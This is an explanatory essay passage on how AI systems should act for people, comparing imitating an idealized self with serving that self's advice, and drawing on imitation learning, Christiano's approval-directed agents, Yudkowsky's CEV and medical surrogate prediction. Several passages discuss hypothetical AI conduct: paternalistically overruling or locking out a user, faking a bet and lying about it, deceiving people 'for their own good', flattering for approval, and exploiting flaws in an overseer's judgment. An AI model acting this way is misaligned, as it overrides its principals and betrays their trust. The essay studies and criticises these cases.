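The last two tasks take place in realistic 3D simulations of buildings. In the object search, imitation did less than half as well as learning from rewards alone, even though only the imitator had a teacher. ADVISOR learned much faster than either, but by the end of training it found the object slightly less often than the rewards-only program. So its advantage depends on the task, and Weihs and colleagues acknowledge that they tested it mainly on navigation.

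In a two-dimensional version of the corridor, they also varied how much further the teacher could see than the student. For each combination, they trained 25 students by behaviour cloning and tested each on 200 rounds. Students did almost as well as possible when they could see exactly as far as their teachers. They did much worse when the teacher could see even a little further, although the largest differences weren't always the most harmful.

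A teacher who sees no more than the student has to search for the goal, so the student can learn to search by copying. If the teacher already knows where the goal is, there is no searching to copy, just as the cinema-goer's fully informed self never looks up the film times. Some philosophers defend the example model by letting A+ know less. Limiting the teacher's knowledge in the same way makes the teacher worse at the task but much better to copy.

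### Later work on better-informed teachers

Developers still use teachers with extra information because learning without one can be very hard. A simulator contains the exact position of every object, while a real robot has only its sensors. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which compares copying such teachers with learning from rewards alone, mentions an earlier project in which simulated robots never learned to walk without the extra information.

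Giving the learner a memory is one way to reduce the imitation gap. Suppose the prize in the door example stays where it is for ten rounds. A learner that remembers which doors have failed will open one wrong door on average before finding the prize, so it earns 9 − 1 = 8 in total, compared with 5 from the slow door. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* studies problems of this kind, in which the learner can eventually work out what the expert knew from the start.

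The training still has to include the learner's own mistakes. The expert never opens a wrong door, so recordings of her can't show what to do after opening one. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* proves that methods that train on situations the learner itself gets into work better for these problems.

Memory helps only if the learner's observations contain the answer. *PriPG-RL* (2026) notes that a program that reacts only to its current observations can't replicate actions that depend on anything else. In *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026), a robot must retrieve an object from a pile, and two arrangements that look the same to the robot can require different movements. The robot therefore gets a record of its past observations and a plan that a simulator works out from the initial scene.

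Developers can also change the teacher. *Racing the Clock* (2026) compares two planning programs as teachers for a robot that searches for objects. One is given the object's location and goes directly to it, while the other must search room by room without that information. *RAIL* (2026) trains the teacher to act in ways compatible with what the student can see. In both cases the student still copies the teacher, but the behavior it copies is closer to what a good advisor would want it to do. Parents do something similar when they wait for the green light at an empty road because a child is watching.

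The same problem occurs when one language model learns from another that has been given the solution. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (2026) examined this on 1,000 mathematics problems. The student model wrote its own solutions, and the paper compared how the student and two teachers would have continued them, with one teacher given the full solution and the other only part of it. In solutions longer than 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the mismatch between the student and the fully informed teacher grew substantially over the last 40%.

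Seeing the full solution instead of part of it helped a teacher most at 256 to 512 tokens. At greater lengths it became a disadvantage of up to 9.1%. This may be partly because the student can't follow a teacher that sees everything, but the teacher also became less reliable as the solution it had to read got longer.

### Copying someone who can do more

In the door example, the expert and the learner differ only in knowledge, but in essays from the mid-2010s Christiano considered machines that lack a human's abilities. These machines are more like the squash player, who can't stay calm the way his idealized self can. Yudkowsky (2016) credits Christiano with the idea of an imitation-based agent, an AI that matches the behaviour of a reference human as closely as possible.

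In *Against mimicry*, Christiano calls such a machine a "copycat". It predicts what its user would do in a situation and does that. Copycats are very appealing because they seem to rule out most disasters, since a machine that does only what its user would do won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. But this assumes that the machine can do what its user would do.

Christiano imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Always knocking them over would match the person 5% of the time, while always stacking them slowly would never match. By many natural measures, the robot therefore imitates the person best by failing every time, even though we want it to stack the blocks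 slowly.

Copying only the beginning of what a more capable agent does can be worse than copying all of it. In *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano observes that if a machine successfully imitates an expert's whole performance, we can in principle be confident that its results will be about as good as the expert's. We can't be as confident if it copies single steps, such as the first step of a complicated plan, because a good first step and a bad one may look alike until we see what follows.

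Suppose a household robot copies an expert mechanic. It can take an engine apart as neatly as she can, but it can't put one back together. It imitates her early steps perfectly, yet its owner would have been better off if it had never started. Professor Procrastinate's promise to review the paper has the same defect, because promising is a good first step only for someone who will write the review.

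Christiano suggests training the machine to give a reason for each step. This could help with the engine if the reason for removing a part mentions how to put it back, because it would then be easier to notice that the robot can't put it back.

He also proposes that the human and the machine imitate each other. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur both attempt a task, and a second AI, Eva, tries to tell which of them did it. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and Hugh tries to pass for Arthur as far as he can while still completing the task. In the block example, Hugh would stack the blocks slowly, so that Arthur could learn something useful by copying him.

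This works only if there is a way of doing the task that both Hugh and Arthur can use. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, neither can imitate the other, and Arthur learns nothing about moving although both can move. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a video game in which humans sometimes collect a star and the AI can't. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human, so the AI wastes time trying to collect stars when it could have scored well by other means. Hugh can fix this by ignoring the stars, but in more complicated tasks he may not be able to tell what Eva has noticed.

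### Approval

Christiano's main alternative to imitation is approval. In *Approval directed agents*, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. *Abstract approval-direction* describes this as choosing the action that the operator would consider good "upon reflection". Hugh can approve of Arthur stacking the blocks slowly even though he would never stack them that way himself. This has the structure of the advice model, because what Arthur does depends on what a more reflective Hugh would think of Arthur's action.

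Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical, so he can be away while Arthur predicts them. Arthur can also predict what Hugh would say after hours of thought or with the help of powerful computers. Hugh has to judge only the next action, whereas judging outcomes directly may require an overseer who can evaluate the whole future of the universe. Christiano thinks this design also makes mistakes less dangerous. If Hugh rates actions carelessly out of apathy, Arthur will do a mediocre job, but it won't vigorously pursue the wrong goal.

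However, approval doesn't by itself solve the problem of the well-informed expert. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is in fact best and 0 to everything else. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying put has 0.01, so Arthur drives across, however terrible a collapse would be.

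Christiano recommends that Hugh give his top rating to the action that is best given what Arthur knows, or that his ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. He thinks Hugh should probably do both. The door example shows why this matters:

| How the learner chooses | Door it opens | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It copies the expert | one of the first three, at random | −1/3 |
| She would rate the winning door 1 and all others 0 | one of the first three | −1/3 |
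| She would rate each door by what it pays | the slow door | 0.5 |
| She would rate highest the best choice given what the learner can see | the slow door | 0.5 |

An expert who only approves of the right answer is no more useful than one who demonstrates it. To be more useful, she has to consider what the learner knows or how much harm its mistakes would do.

One of the objections Christiano lists to his own proposal is that Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to both Arthur and Hugh. In chess, it would choose moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the moves that win. Christiano hopes to deal with this by giving Hugh AI assistants and gradually improving them. The proposal's success then depends on whether Hugh can keep up with what he is judging.

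Hugh might also change his mind in strange ways if he thought for long enough. He might stop caring about the real world or decide that he is living in a simulation. This is like Sobel's worry that A+ might lose sympathy with ordinary lives. Christiano responds by asking what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Hugh's values are unlikely to change much in that time, but he may not learn much either.

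A more serious objection is that an AI searching for highly rated actions may find ones that Hugh rates highly only because he misunderstands them. Christiano replied that Arthur could also choose its internal steps by asking what Hugh would approve of. If Hugh wouldn't approve of looking for flaws in his own judgment, Arthur wouldn't look for them. But he wasn't sure that developers could build an intelligent system this way without it pursuing goals internally, and he called this probably the most important question to follow up.

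In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that a sufficiently advanced program trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Two of the arguments come from Yudkowsky and one from Christiano, but Christiano's argument about the blocks is not among the six. Even if Cohen and Hutter are right about all six, a program can be safe in this sense and still do its job badly, like a robot that knocks over its blocks every time.

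## AI that acts for people as they are

An AI may plan much better than the person it works for, its principal, but it usually can't change what that person is like. When the principal is ignorant, weak-willed or ill, the example and advice models can therefore imply that the AI should do very different things.

### A gambler's savings

Suppose Ray, a recovering gambler, asks an AI assistant to look after his savings of £10,000. If he relapses, he will lose any money he can get at. The assistant can use a fund that returns 6% a year and lets him withdraw at any time, or an account that pays 4% and locks the money until the end of the year. Ray's idealized self, Ray+, never gambles, so he would choose the fund and finish the year with £10,600. On the example model, the assistant should choose the fund too.

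Ray himself has a 30% chance of relapsing this year. The fund is therefore worth 0.7 × £10,600 = £7,420 to him on average, compared with £10,400 from the locked account. Ray+ would want the assistant to lock the money away, even if the chance of a relapse were only 2%.

The advice model also allows a more careful plan. Ray may need cash if his boiler breaks, so the assistant could keep £1,000 in the fund and lock up the other £9,000. He would then end the year with £10,102 on average. This is £298 less than if the assistant locked up everything, which may be a reasonable price for having emergency cash.

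A defender of the example model could reply that a fully rational Ray would lock the money away today, just as the woman who has taken a sleeping pill gives her car keys to a friend. This is right if Ray+ only has to be rational when he invests. But an assistant that learned by copying disciplined investors wouldn't learn to do this, because they stay disciplined all year and have no reason to put their savings out of reach.

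Ray's ignorance also causes trouble. If the fund fell by a tenth in March, Ray+ would know that such falls are common and do nothing, but Ray might panic and sell. An assistant that only copied Ray+ would also do nothing, whereas Ray+ would probably want it to warn Ray in January that such a fall was possible.

Now suppose that Ray has relapsed, and at two in the morning he tells the assistant to send £500 to a betting site. Ray+ wouldn't place the bet or want the assistant to place it for Ray. In Ray's place, Ray+ would go to bed, so the example model gives the assistant no guidance beyond refusing. On the advice model, the assistant also has to consider what Ray will do if it refuses. He may borrow the £500 at a ruinous interest rate, so Ray+ might want the assistant to delay the transfer until the morning, remind Ray what he lost last time, or suggest that he phone his sister.

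### Six ways to help Fred

Yudkowsky lists six ways to help Fred, who asks for box A when the diamond he wants is in box B:

| What the helper does | Who chooses the box | What Fred is likely to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Advises Fred to ask for box B | Fred | where the diamond is, if he believes the helper |
| Opens both boxes and lets him look | Fred | where the diamond is |
| Hands him box B | the helper | that he guessed wrong |
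| Destroys box A with a flamethrower | the helper, in effect | that the helper wanted him to have box B |
| Secretly moves the diamond to box A | Fred | that he guessed right, which is false |
| Lets him take the empty box | Fred | to be more careful next time |

The first five can all end with Fred holding the diamond, so we can't choose between them just by knowing that Fred+ wants him to have it. But Fred+ can also have wishes about *how* Fred gets it. Someone learning chess, for example, wants to win but usually doesn't want her teacher to lose on purpose. Fred+ might similarly want Fred to find the diamond by looking in the boxes, and might object to a trick that leaves Fred too confident in his guesses.

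The example model is much less helpful here, because a Fred+ choosing for himself wouldn't have to decide whether to explain his choice to anyone. A machine that copied his choice would presumably give Fred box B without explaining why, and Fred, who asked for box A, might well give it back.

Letting Fred make his own mistake is sometimes the kindest option. Suppose the diamond is worth 100, and he will lose 30 through carelessness in each of five later choices. If losing the diamond would cure his carelessness, it would save him 150, so Fred+ might want him to lose it. But he might learn the same lesson by looking into both boxes, and then he could keep the diamond too.

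Ray's assistant has the same options. It could tell him the odds, show him a list of his past losses, move the £500 into the locked account, or block every betting site. It could also pretend to place the bet, keep the money safe and tell him that he lost. Or it could let him bet £20 and hope that he learns from losing it. This is risky, because gamblers often respond to a loss by betting more to win the money back. Ray+ would know whether Ray does this, and would want the assistant to act accordingly.

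### How far a helper should go

Yudkowsky thinks human helpers should act on a guess about what a friend really wants only if the friend would readily agree with it, because people often misjudge each other's wishes and like to interfere. He wouldn't believe a politician who claimed to be following Fred's deeper wishes while Fred was protesting. He allows exceptions, such as parents and their children.

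Giving Fred box B is within this limit, because he would agree as soon as he learned where the diamond was. Ray's case is harder, because he would readily agree on a calm afternoon that the assistant should keep his money away from betting sites, but he wouldn't agree at two in the morning. If a helper always needs the person's agreement at that moment, nobody is allowed to help Ray during a relapse.

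The assistant can deal with this by asking Ray beforehand. On the calm afternoon, he could tell it to hold any transfer to a betting site for 24 hours, whatever he says later. If it then held the £500 when he demanded it, the assistant would be following his own earlier decision and wouldn't have to rely on its theory of what Ray+ wants. This fits Rosati's view that A+ has authority only if the actual person would accept it when calm and thinking clearly.

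Yudkowsky doesn't think the same limit should apply to a being with vast powers. He imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly tells it to stop answering back, and the genie grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between granting the wish in this case and shooting someone. "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," he writes, so they need different precautions.

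Ray's assistant is much closer to a human helper than to a genie. It controls £10,000 and can't read Ray's mind, so it may easily misjudge what he would want. It may not share the human urge to meddle, but a company that earns fees on deposits could train an assistant to find reasons why its customers shouldn't withdraw their money. Both of Yudkowsky's reasons for the limit therefore still apply to some extent. The genie example shows, though, that accepting Ray's decision is different from carrying it out. If he wants to do something disastrous, the assistant can refuse to take part without trying to control what else he does.

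Some people can neither agree nor disagree with a plan. Yudkowsky discusses infants, people with brain damage and people with Alzheimer's disease when he explains why CEV doesn't start by giving everyone their own extrapolated wish. A six-month-old baby's mind may not contain any wish to become an adult human, and that plan comes from its genes and parents. An AI that extrapolated only what was in the baby's mind might produce a "super-infant", a powerful mind that never became recognizably human. Similarly, a person with advanced Alzheimer's may no longer have thoughts complex enough to include a wish to be rescued.

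Yudkowsky thinks that it would be a terrible mistake to divert infants in this way, but he isn't certain. A wiser civilization might ask what was wrong with letting them go their own way. It might also decide that some minds have to develop further before they can choose, as a six-year-old has to grow up before deciding what sort of person to be. He would leave this to the extrapolated wishes of humankind as a whole.

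Infants are a problem for both models, because both need an idealized self (A+) and an infant could grow into many different adults. It seems much better for the AI to ask what would be good for the child, as a loving parent would, than to ask which of these adults to obey. For someone with Alzheimer's, the person they were before they became ill is at least an obvious alternative to their present mind. Doctors and judges have relied on this idea for decades.

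### Deciding for patients who can't

When patients can't make their own medical decisions, a surrogate, such as a relative, often decides for them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes two standards that surrogates can follow. Under the *best interests* standard, they choose whatever most benefits the patient's overall well-being. Under *substituted judgment*, they choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into the factual question of what the patient would decide in the current circumstances if they could, and the moral claim that it is right to act on the answer.

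The factual question sounds like the example model, since it puts a capable version of the patient in the patient's place. Taken too literally, it goes wrong in the same way. If a permanently unconscious woman were able to decide, she would be conscious, and she might then have good reason to want treatment.

The New Jersey Supreme Court avoided this mistake in *In Re Quinlan* (1976). Karen Quinlan was 22 and in a vegetative state from which the court believed she would never recover. A respirator was helping to keep her alive. Her father wanted permission to have it withdrawn, and her doctors had refused. The court imagined that Karen was "miraculously lucid for an interval" and understood that her condition was irreversible. It had no doubt that she could then choose to end her life support, even if this meant she would die.

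The court added in brackets that the interval wouldn't change the prognosis of "the condition to which she would soon return". This is the most important part of the thought experiment, because otherwise the miracle might have cured her, and a healthy woman of 22 would presumably want to go on living. Instead, a lucid Karen decides what should happen to a Karen who will never be lucid again, much as A+ does for A on the advice model.

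A modest version of the example model can also explain the court's reasoning, since the lucid Karen decides while she still can, like the woman with the sleeping pill. The court's wording rules out only an idealized Karen who stays well. Short summaries of the case can easily leave out that her lucidity is temporary. For instance, the Petrie-Flom Center at Harvard Law School describes the surrogate's task as judging what the patient would want done in the circumstances "if miraculously competent". This is accurate as long as the circumstances include the patient's return to unconsciousness.

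The court asked what Karen would choose but admitted that it couldn't tell, because her friends' testimony about conversations with her carried too little weight. It therefore allowed her guardian and family to use their "best judgment" about what she would have decided. Although the case was about one woman's right to choose, the court also relied partly on what other people would want. It thought that the overwhelming majority would make the same choice for themselves or for those closest to them.

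### How well relatives and AI systems predict patients' choices

Surrogates often misjudge what a patient would want. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites a systematic review that found errors in about a third of cases, and *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* claims that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. Both claims could be true if "chance" means always guessing the most common choice, rather than guessing at random between two options, which would be wrong half the time. If 70% of patients would refuse a certain treatment, a stranger who always guessed "refuse" would be right 70% of the time, slightly more often than a daughter who was right two thirds of the time.

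According to *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, previous research suggests that earlier conversations about end-of-life care may not make surrogates significantly more accurate. The conversations only seem to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. Surrogates formally appointed by the patient don't appear to do better than others.

This is why some ethicists want to use computers. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a "patient preference predictor". As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, it would use surveys to find how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age, religion and education, and then estimate what a particular patient would want. Critics objected that even an accurate prediction of this kind wouldn't respect the patient's autonomy, because it wouldn't depend on the patient's own values or reasons.

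Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, defend a personalized version. They would train a language model on information about the individual patient, including the patient's own writing. They haven't yet finished and tested a detailed prototype, but other researchers have built something similar with different methods. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* used data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to train three models. One used only demographic information, another used data of the kind usually found in electronic health records, and a third also used richer information about individual preferences.

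Earp and colleagues report that the prototype was up to 70.6% accurate, which at least matches typical estimates for human surrogates. They also mention a language model that used interviews with people to predict their attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. That is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later, but the questions weren't about medical treatment.

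At 70.6% accuracy, almost three predictions in ten are wrong. It is also unclear how well this figure applies to real patients. Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient, so they usually test predictions against healthy people's answers about imaginary illnesses. Earp and colleagues point out that even if a patient recovers, the illness may have changed what they want. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. A system could therefore predict perfectly what people would have said last year and still often be wrong about what they would say now.

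These changes also make it unclear whose wishes should count. Suppose a woman always said she would rather die than depend on others, but now has dementia, depends on others, and enjoys sitting in the garden. Substituted judgment gives authority to her former self. But that self may be like the A+ who looks down on ordinary lives, because she judged a dependent life without knowing its pleasures. Earp and colleagues think that patients' current attitudes may deserve consideration in their own right. An advisor who cared about this woman would surely want her doctors to notice how she feels in the garden.

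Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, poses a dilemma for defenders of personalized predictors. If a patient's messages and other records show what she wanted, her family can read them directly, so nobody needs a prediction. If they don't, the system will produce a plausible answer that depends at best on what people like her tend to want. This objection is strong when the evidence is clear or absent, but weaker when the evidence consists of twenty remarks scattered through ten years of email, which no family could find in time. An AI could find them and show them to the family without claiming to speak for the patient.

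Predictions can be put to better use if people can check them. Earp and colleagues welcome a suggestion that the system could draft an advance directive, a document that records a person's treatment wishes, while that person is still well enough to correct it. Most people never write one, so a draft might help a lot. Once the patient has approved it, her doctors are following her decision and don't have to trust the prediction. Ray does much the same when he agrees to the 24-hour delay.

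### Whether the advice model licenses paternalism

The advice model seems to give an AI an excuse for almost anything it does to its principal. If Ray complains that the assistant has blocked his card, it can reply that Ray+, the real and wise Ray, agrees with it. Ray can't prove otherwise, because Ray+ doesn't exist. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) supports AI that helps people flourish, but warns that such a system could have hidden views about how to live, push its users towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness.

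Yudkowsky has a similar fear. He mentions *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from harm and distress but disregard the other things people love, such as liberty. He hopes to preserve self-reliance, among other human values. He also suggests that a good society based on CEV would have a few background rules that everyone could understand, and wouldn't try to perfect every detail of individual lives.

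This worry also applies to the example model. If an assistant managed Ray's money exactly as Ray+ would, it would still be ignoring what Ray says. The example model might even be worse in this respect, because Ray+ would be spending his own money and wouldn't need anyone's permission. Someone who advises an assistant about another person's money at least has to think about how that person will feel.

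Advice theorists can also reply that A+ may want the AI to respect A's choices. Most people care about running their own lives, and if A+ takes A's basic concerns as given, he has to care about this on A's behalf. He may also want A to get better at making decisions, which takes practice.

A further reason is that the AI can only guess what A+ wants. Suppose overruling Ray is worth 10 when the assistant has judged Ray+'s wishes correctly and −30 when it hasn't. If it judges correctly 70% of the time, overruling him is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average. So Ray+ would want the assistant to follow a policy of not overruling Ray, even if Ray+ would welcome it on some nights. The case of the trapped miners has the same structure.

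A gentler policy may still be worthwhile. If delaying a transfer until the morning does 6 units of good when the assistant is right and 2 units of harm when it is wrong, the delay is worth 3.6 on average. Ray+ would want the assistant to delay the transfer, not forbid it. If the assistant's predictions were less reliable or its mistakes more harmful, he would want it to leave Ray alone.

The reply has a limit, because it makes Ray's freedom depend on what Ray+ happens to want. Many people think that a competent adult has a right to waste his own money, whether or not a wiser version of him would approve. If they are correct, the advice model needs a separate rule about consent, which we can't expect to derive from the wishes of A+.

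Laukkonen and colleagues propose something close to such a rule. They distinguish "consented guidance", in which users authorize a system to help them live up to their own higher goals, from "technocratic imposition", in which somebody else chooses or enforces the goals. People should be able to choose between an assistant that simply follows instructions and one that supports their long-term development.

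This proposal is attractive, but it needs a rule for when people can withdraw their consent. If Ray can cancel the 24-hour delay at any moment, he will do so as soon as he wants to bet, but if he can never cancel it, a decision he made on one calm afternoon will bind him for life. The obvious compromise is to let him cancel at any time but have the change take effect a day later, so that if he has really changed his mind, he has to wait only once.

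### The instructions that developers write

Developers already guide AI systems with written principles. Laukkonen and colleagues describe model specifications, which set out how a system should behave, and constitutional AI, a method in which a model critiques its own answers against a list of principles. Developers also train models to have character traits such as curiosity and honesty. Laukkonen and colleagues think that these methods, which developers have so far used mostly to prevent harm, could also encourage virtues.

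Small differences in the wording of such principles can decide which model a system follows. Ray's bank could write any of these:

| Instruction to the assistant | What it fits |
|---|---|
| Invest as the customer would if he were wise and disciplined | example model |
| Do what the customer, on reflection, would want you to do for him | advice model |
| Do what the customer would endorse on reflection | either, but more naturally the advice model |
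| Be honest and considerate | neither |

The third instruction is ambiguous because it doesn't specify what the customer endorses. He might endorse leaving all his savings in the fund for a disciplined investor, but not for himself. The last instruction describes a good assistant and doesn't mention an idealized customer. It could still lead to the right behaviour, since a considerate assistant would probably ask about the gambling.

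Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, give an instruction that resembles the example model. Researchers once worried that a cleaning robot couldn't distinguish a stray sweet wrapper, which it should throw away, from a stray phone, which it should keep. Leibo and colleagues think that a robot based on a language model can already do this, so we can just tell it to behave as a human janitor would. The janitor isn't an idealized version of anyone, but the robot still has to do what someone else would do in its place. The instruction works well for wrappers and phones, but it would work badly if a janitor would lift a heavy vase to dust underneath and the robot was too weak to hold it.

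By contrast, consented guidance is close to the advice model, because it is based on what people with a clear view of their own goals would want a system to do for them. Unlike in the advice model, the actual user has to authorize the guidance.

### Alternatives to extrapolated wishes

Some recent work rejects extrapolated wishes as a target for AI, or gives them a smaller role. Leibo and colleagues object to the idea that people disagree only because they misunderstand something, and that there is a goal "everyone's better self would endorse". They think societies whose members want different things hold together because they have ways of resolving conflicts. An attempt to find a common goal might end with one group imposing its values on the others.

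They would rather have AI systems behave *appropriately*, which means following the norms of the situation. People behave differently with friends than at the office, and a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from one that deals with customers. An assistant can follow such norms without knowing anything about A+. For Ray's assistant, the norms might include carrying out lawful instructions, giving fair warning of risks and never lying about his balance.

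This is good guidance for most of what the assistant does. But Leibo and colleagues admit that shared ideas of what is appropriate can also keep bad behaviour going. If everyone in Ray's town bets on Saturdays, the local norm may be to lend a friend £20 and wish him luck. We need to know something about Ray to see why an assistant shouldn't do this for him. Their objection is also mainly about groups, so it casts doubt on the search for agreement in CEV, but much less on the idea that Ray would want something different for himself if he thought more clearly.

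Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for a fixed minimum standard, or "floor". An AI should be as competent as possible at solving people's actual problems, but only in ways that are accurate, honest and lawful. Within these limits, it can adapt to people's different values. Kazeev and Phan also discuss a proposal by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) that everyone an AI affects should negotiate the standards it follows, but they worry that people with bad values would negotiate bad standards.

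They agree with Yudkowsky that an AI shouldn't simply follow people's present preferences. They also think CEV already includes part of their floor, because working out what people would want if they "knew more" and "thought faster" requires accuracy and competence. But CEV doesn't guarantee honesty. An AI that follows CEV might conclude that idealized people would approve of some well-meant lies, and it would then tell those lies. The floor would rule them out even if people's idealized selves approved.

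Kazeev and Phan have a good reason for being strict. If developers reward an AI for improving people's lives, it may discover that patients take their medicine more reliably when it exaggerates the benefits, and that runners train harder when it overstates their chances. It will then learn to deceive people for their own good, whereas a flattering AI deceives them to win their approval. Kazeev and Phan would let an AI do only what an honest doctor might do, such as choosing what to emphasize and when to bring up bad news.

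Their rule forbids secretly moving Fred's diamond and pretending to place Ray's bet, but not the flamethrower. An assistant can truthfully tell Ray that it has locked him out of his savings for his own good, so honesty protects him from manipulation but not from control. The requirement to act lawfully might help, since the money is legally his, unless he has already signed a contract that allows the lockout.

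The floor also seems to rely on some idealization. Kazeev and Phan say that it expresses what people aspire to when they reflect on the kind of AI they would want to encounter. This appeals to wishes people would have on reflection, which is rather like asking A+ which rules an AI should follow. They could point to their separate argument that almost any goal is easier to achieve if people have accurate information and predictable rules. That argument supports honesty in general, but it doesn't show that an AI should never tell a helpful lie.

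The man whose friends are planning a surprise party is a difficult case for Kazeev and Phan's view. He asks his assistant whether anything is happening on Saturday. A+ would want it to keep the secret, perhaps even by saying no. On their view, the assistant can't say no, but it can decline to discuss the matter. If it declines only when there is a party, he will soon guess, so it would have to decline whenever he asked about a Saturday. Since he often needs to check his diary, A+ might prefer the occasional lie.
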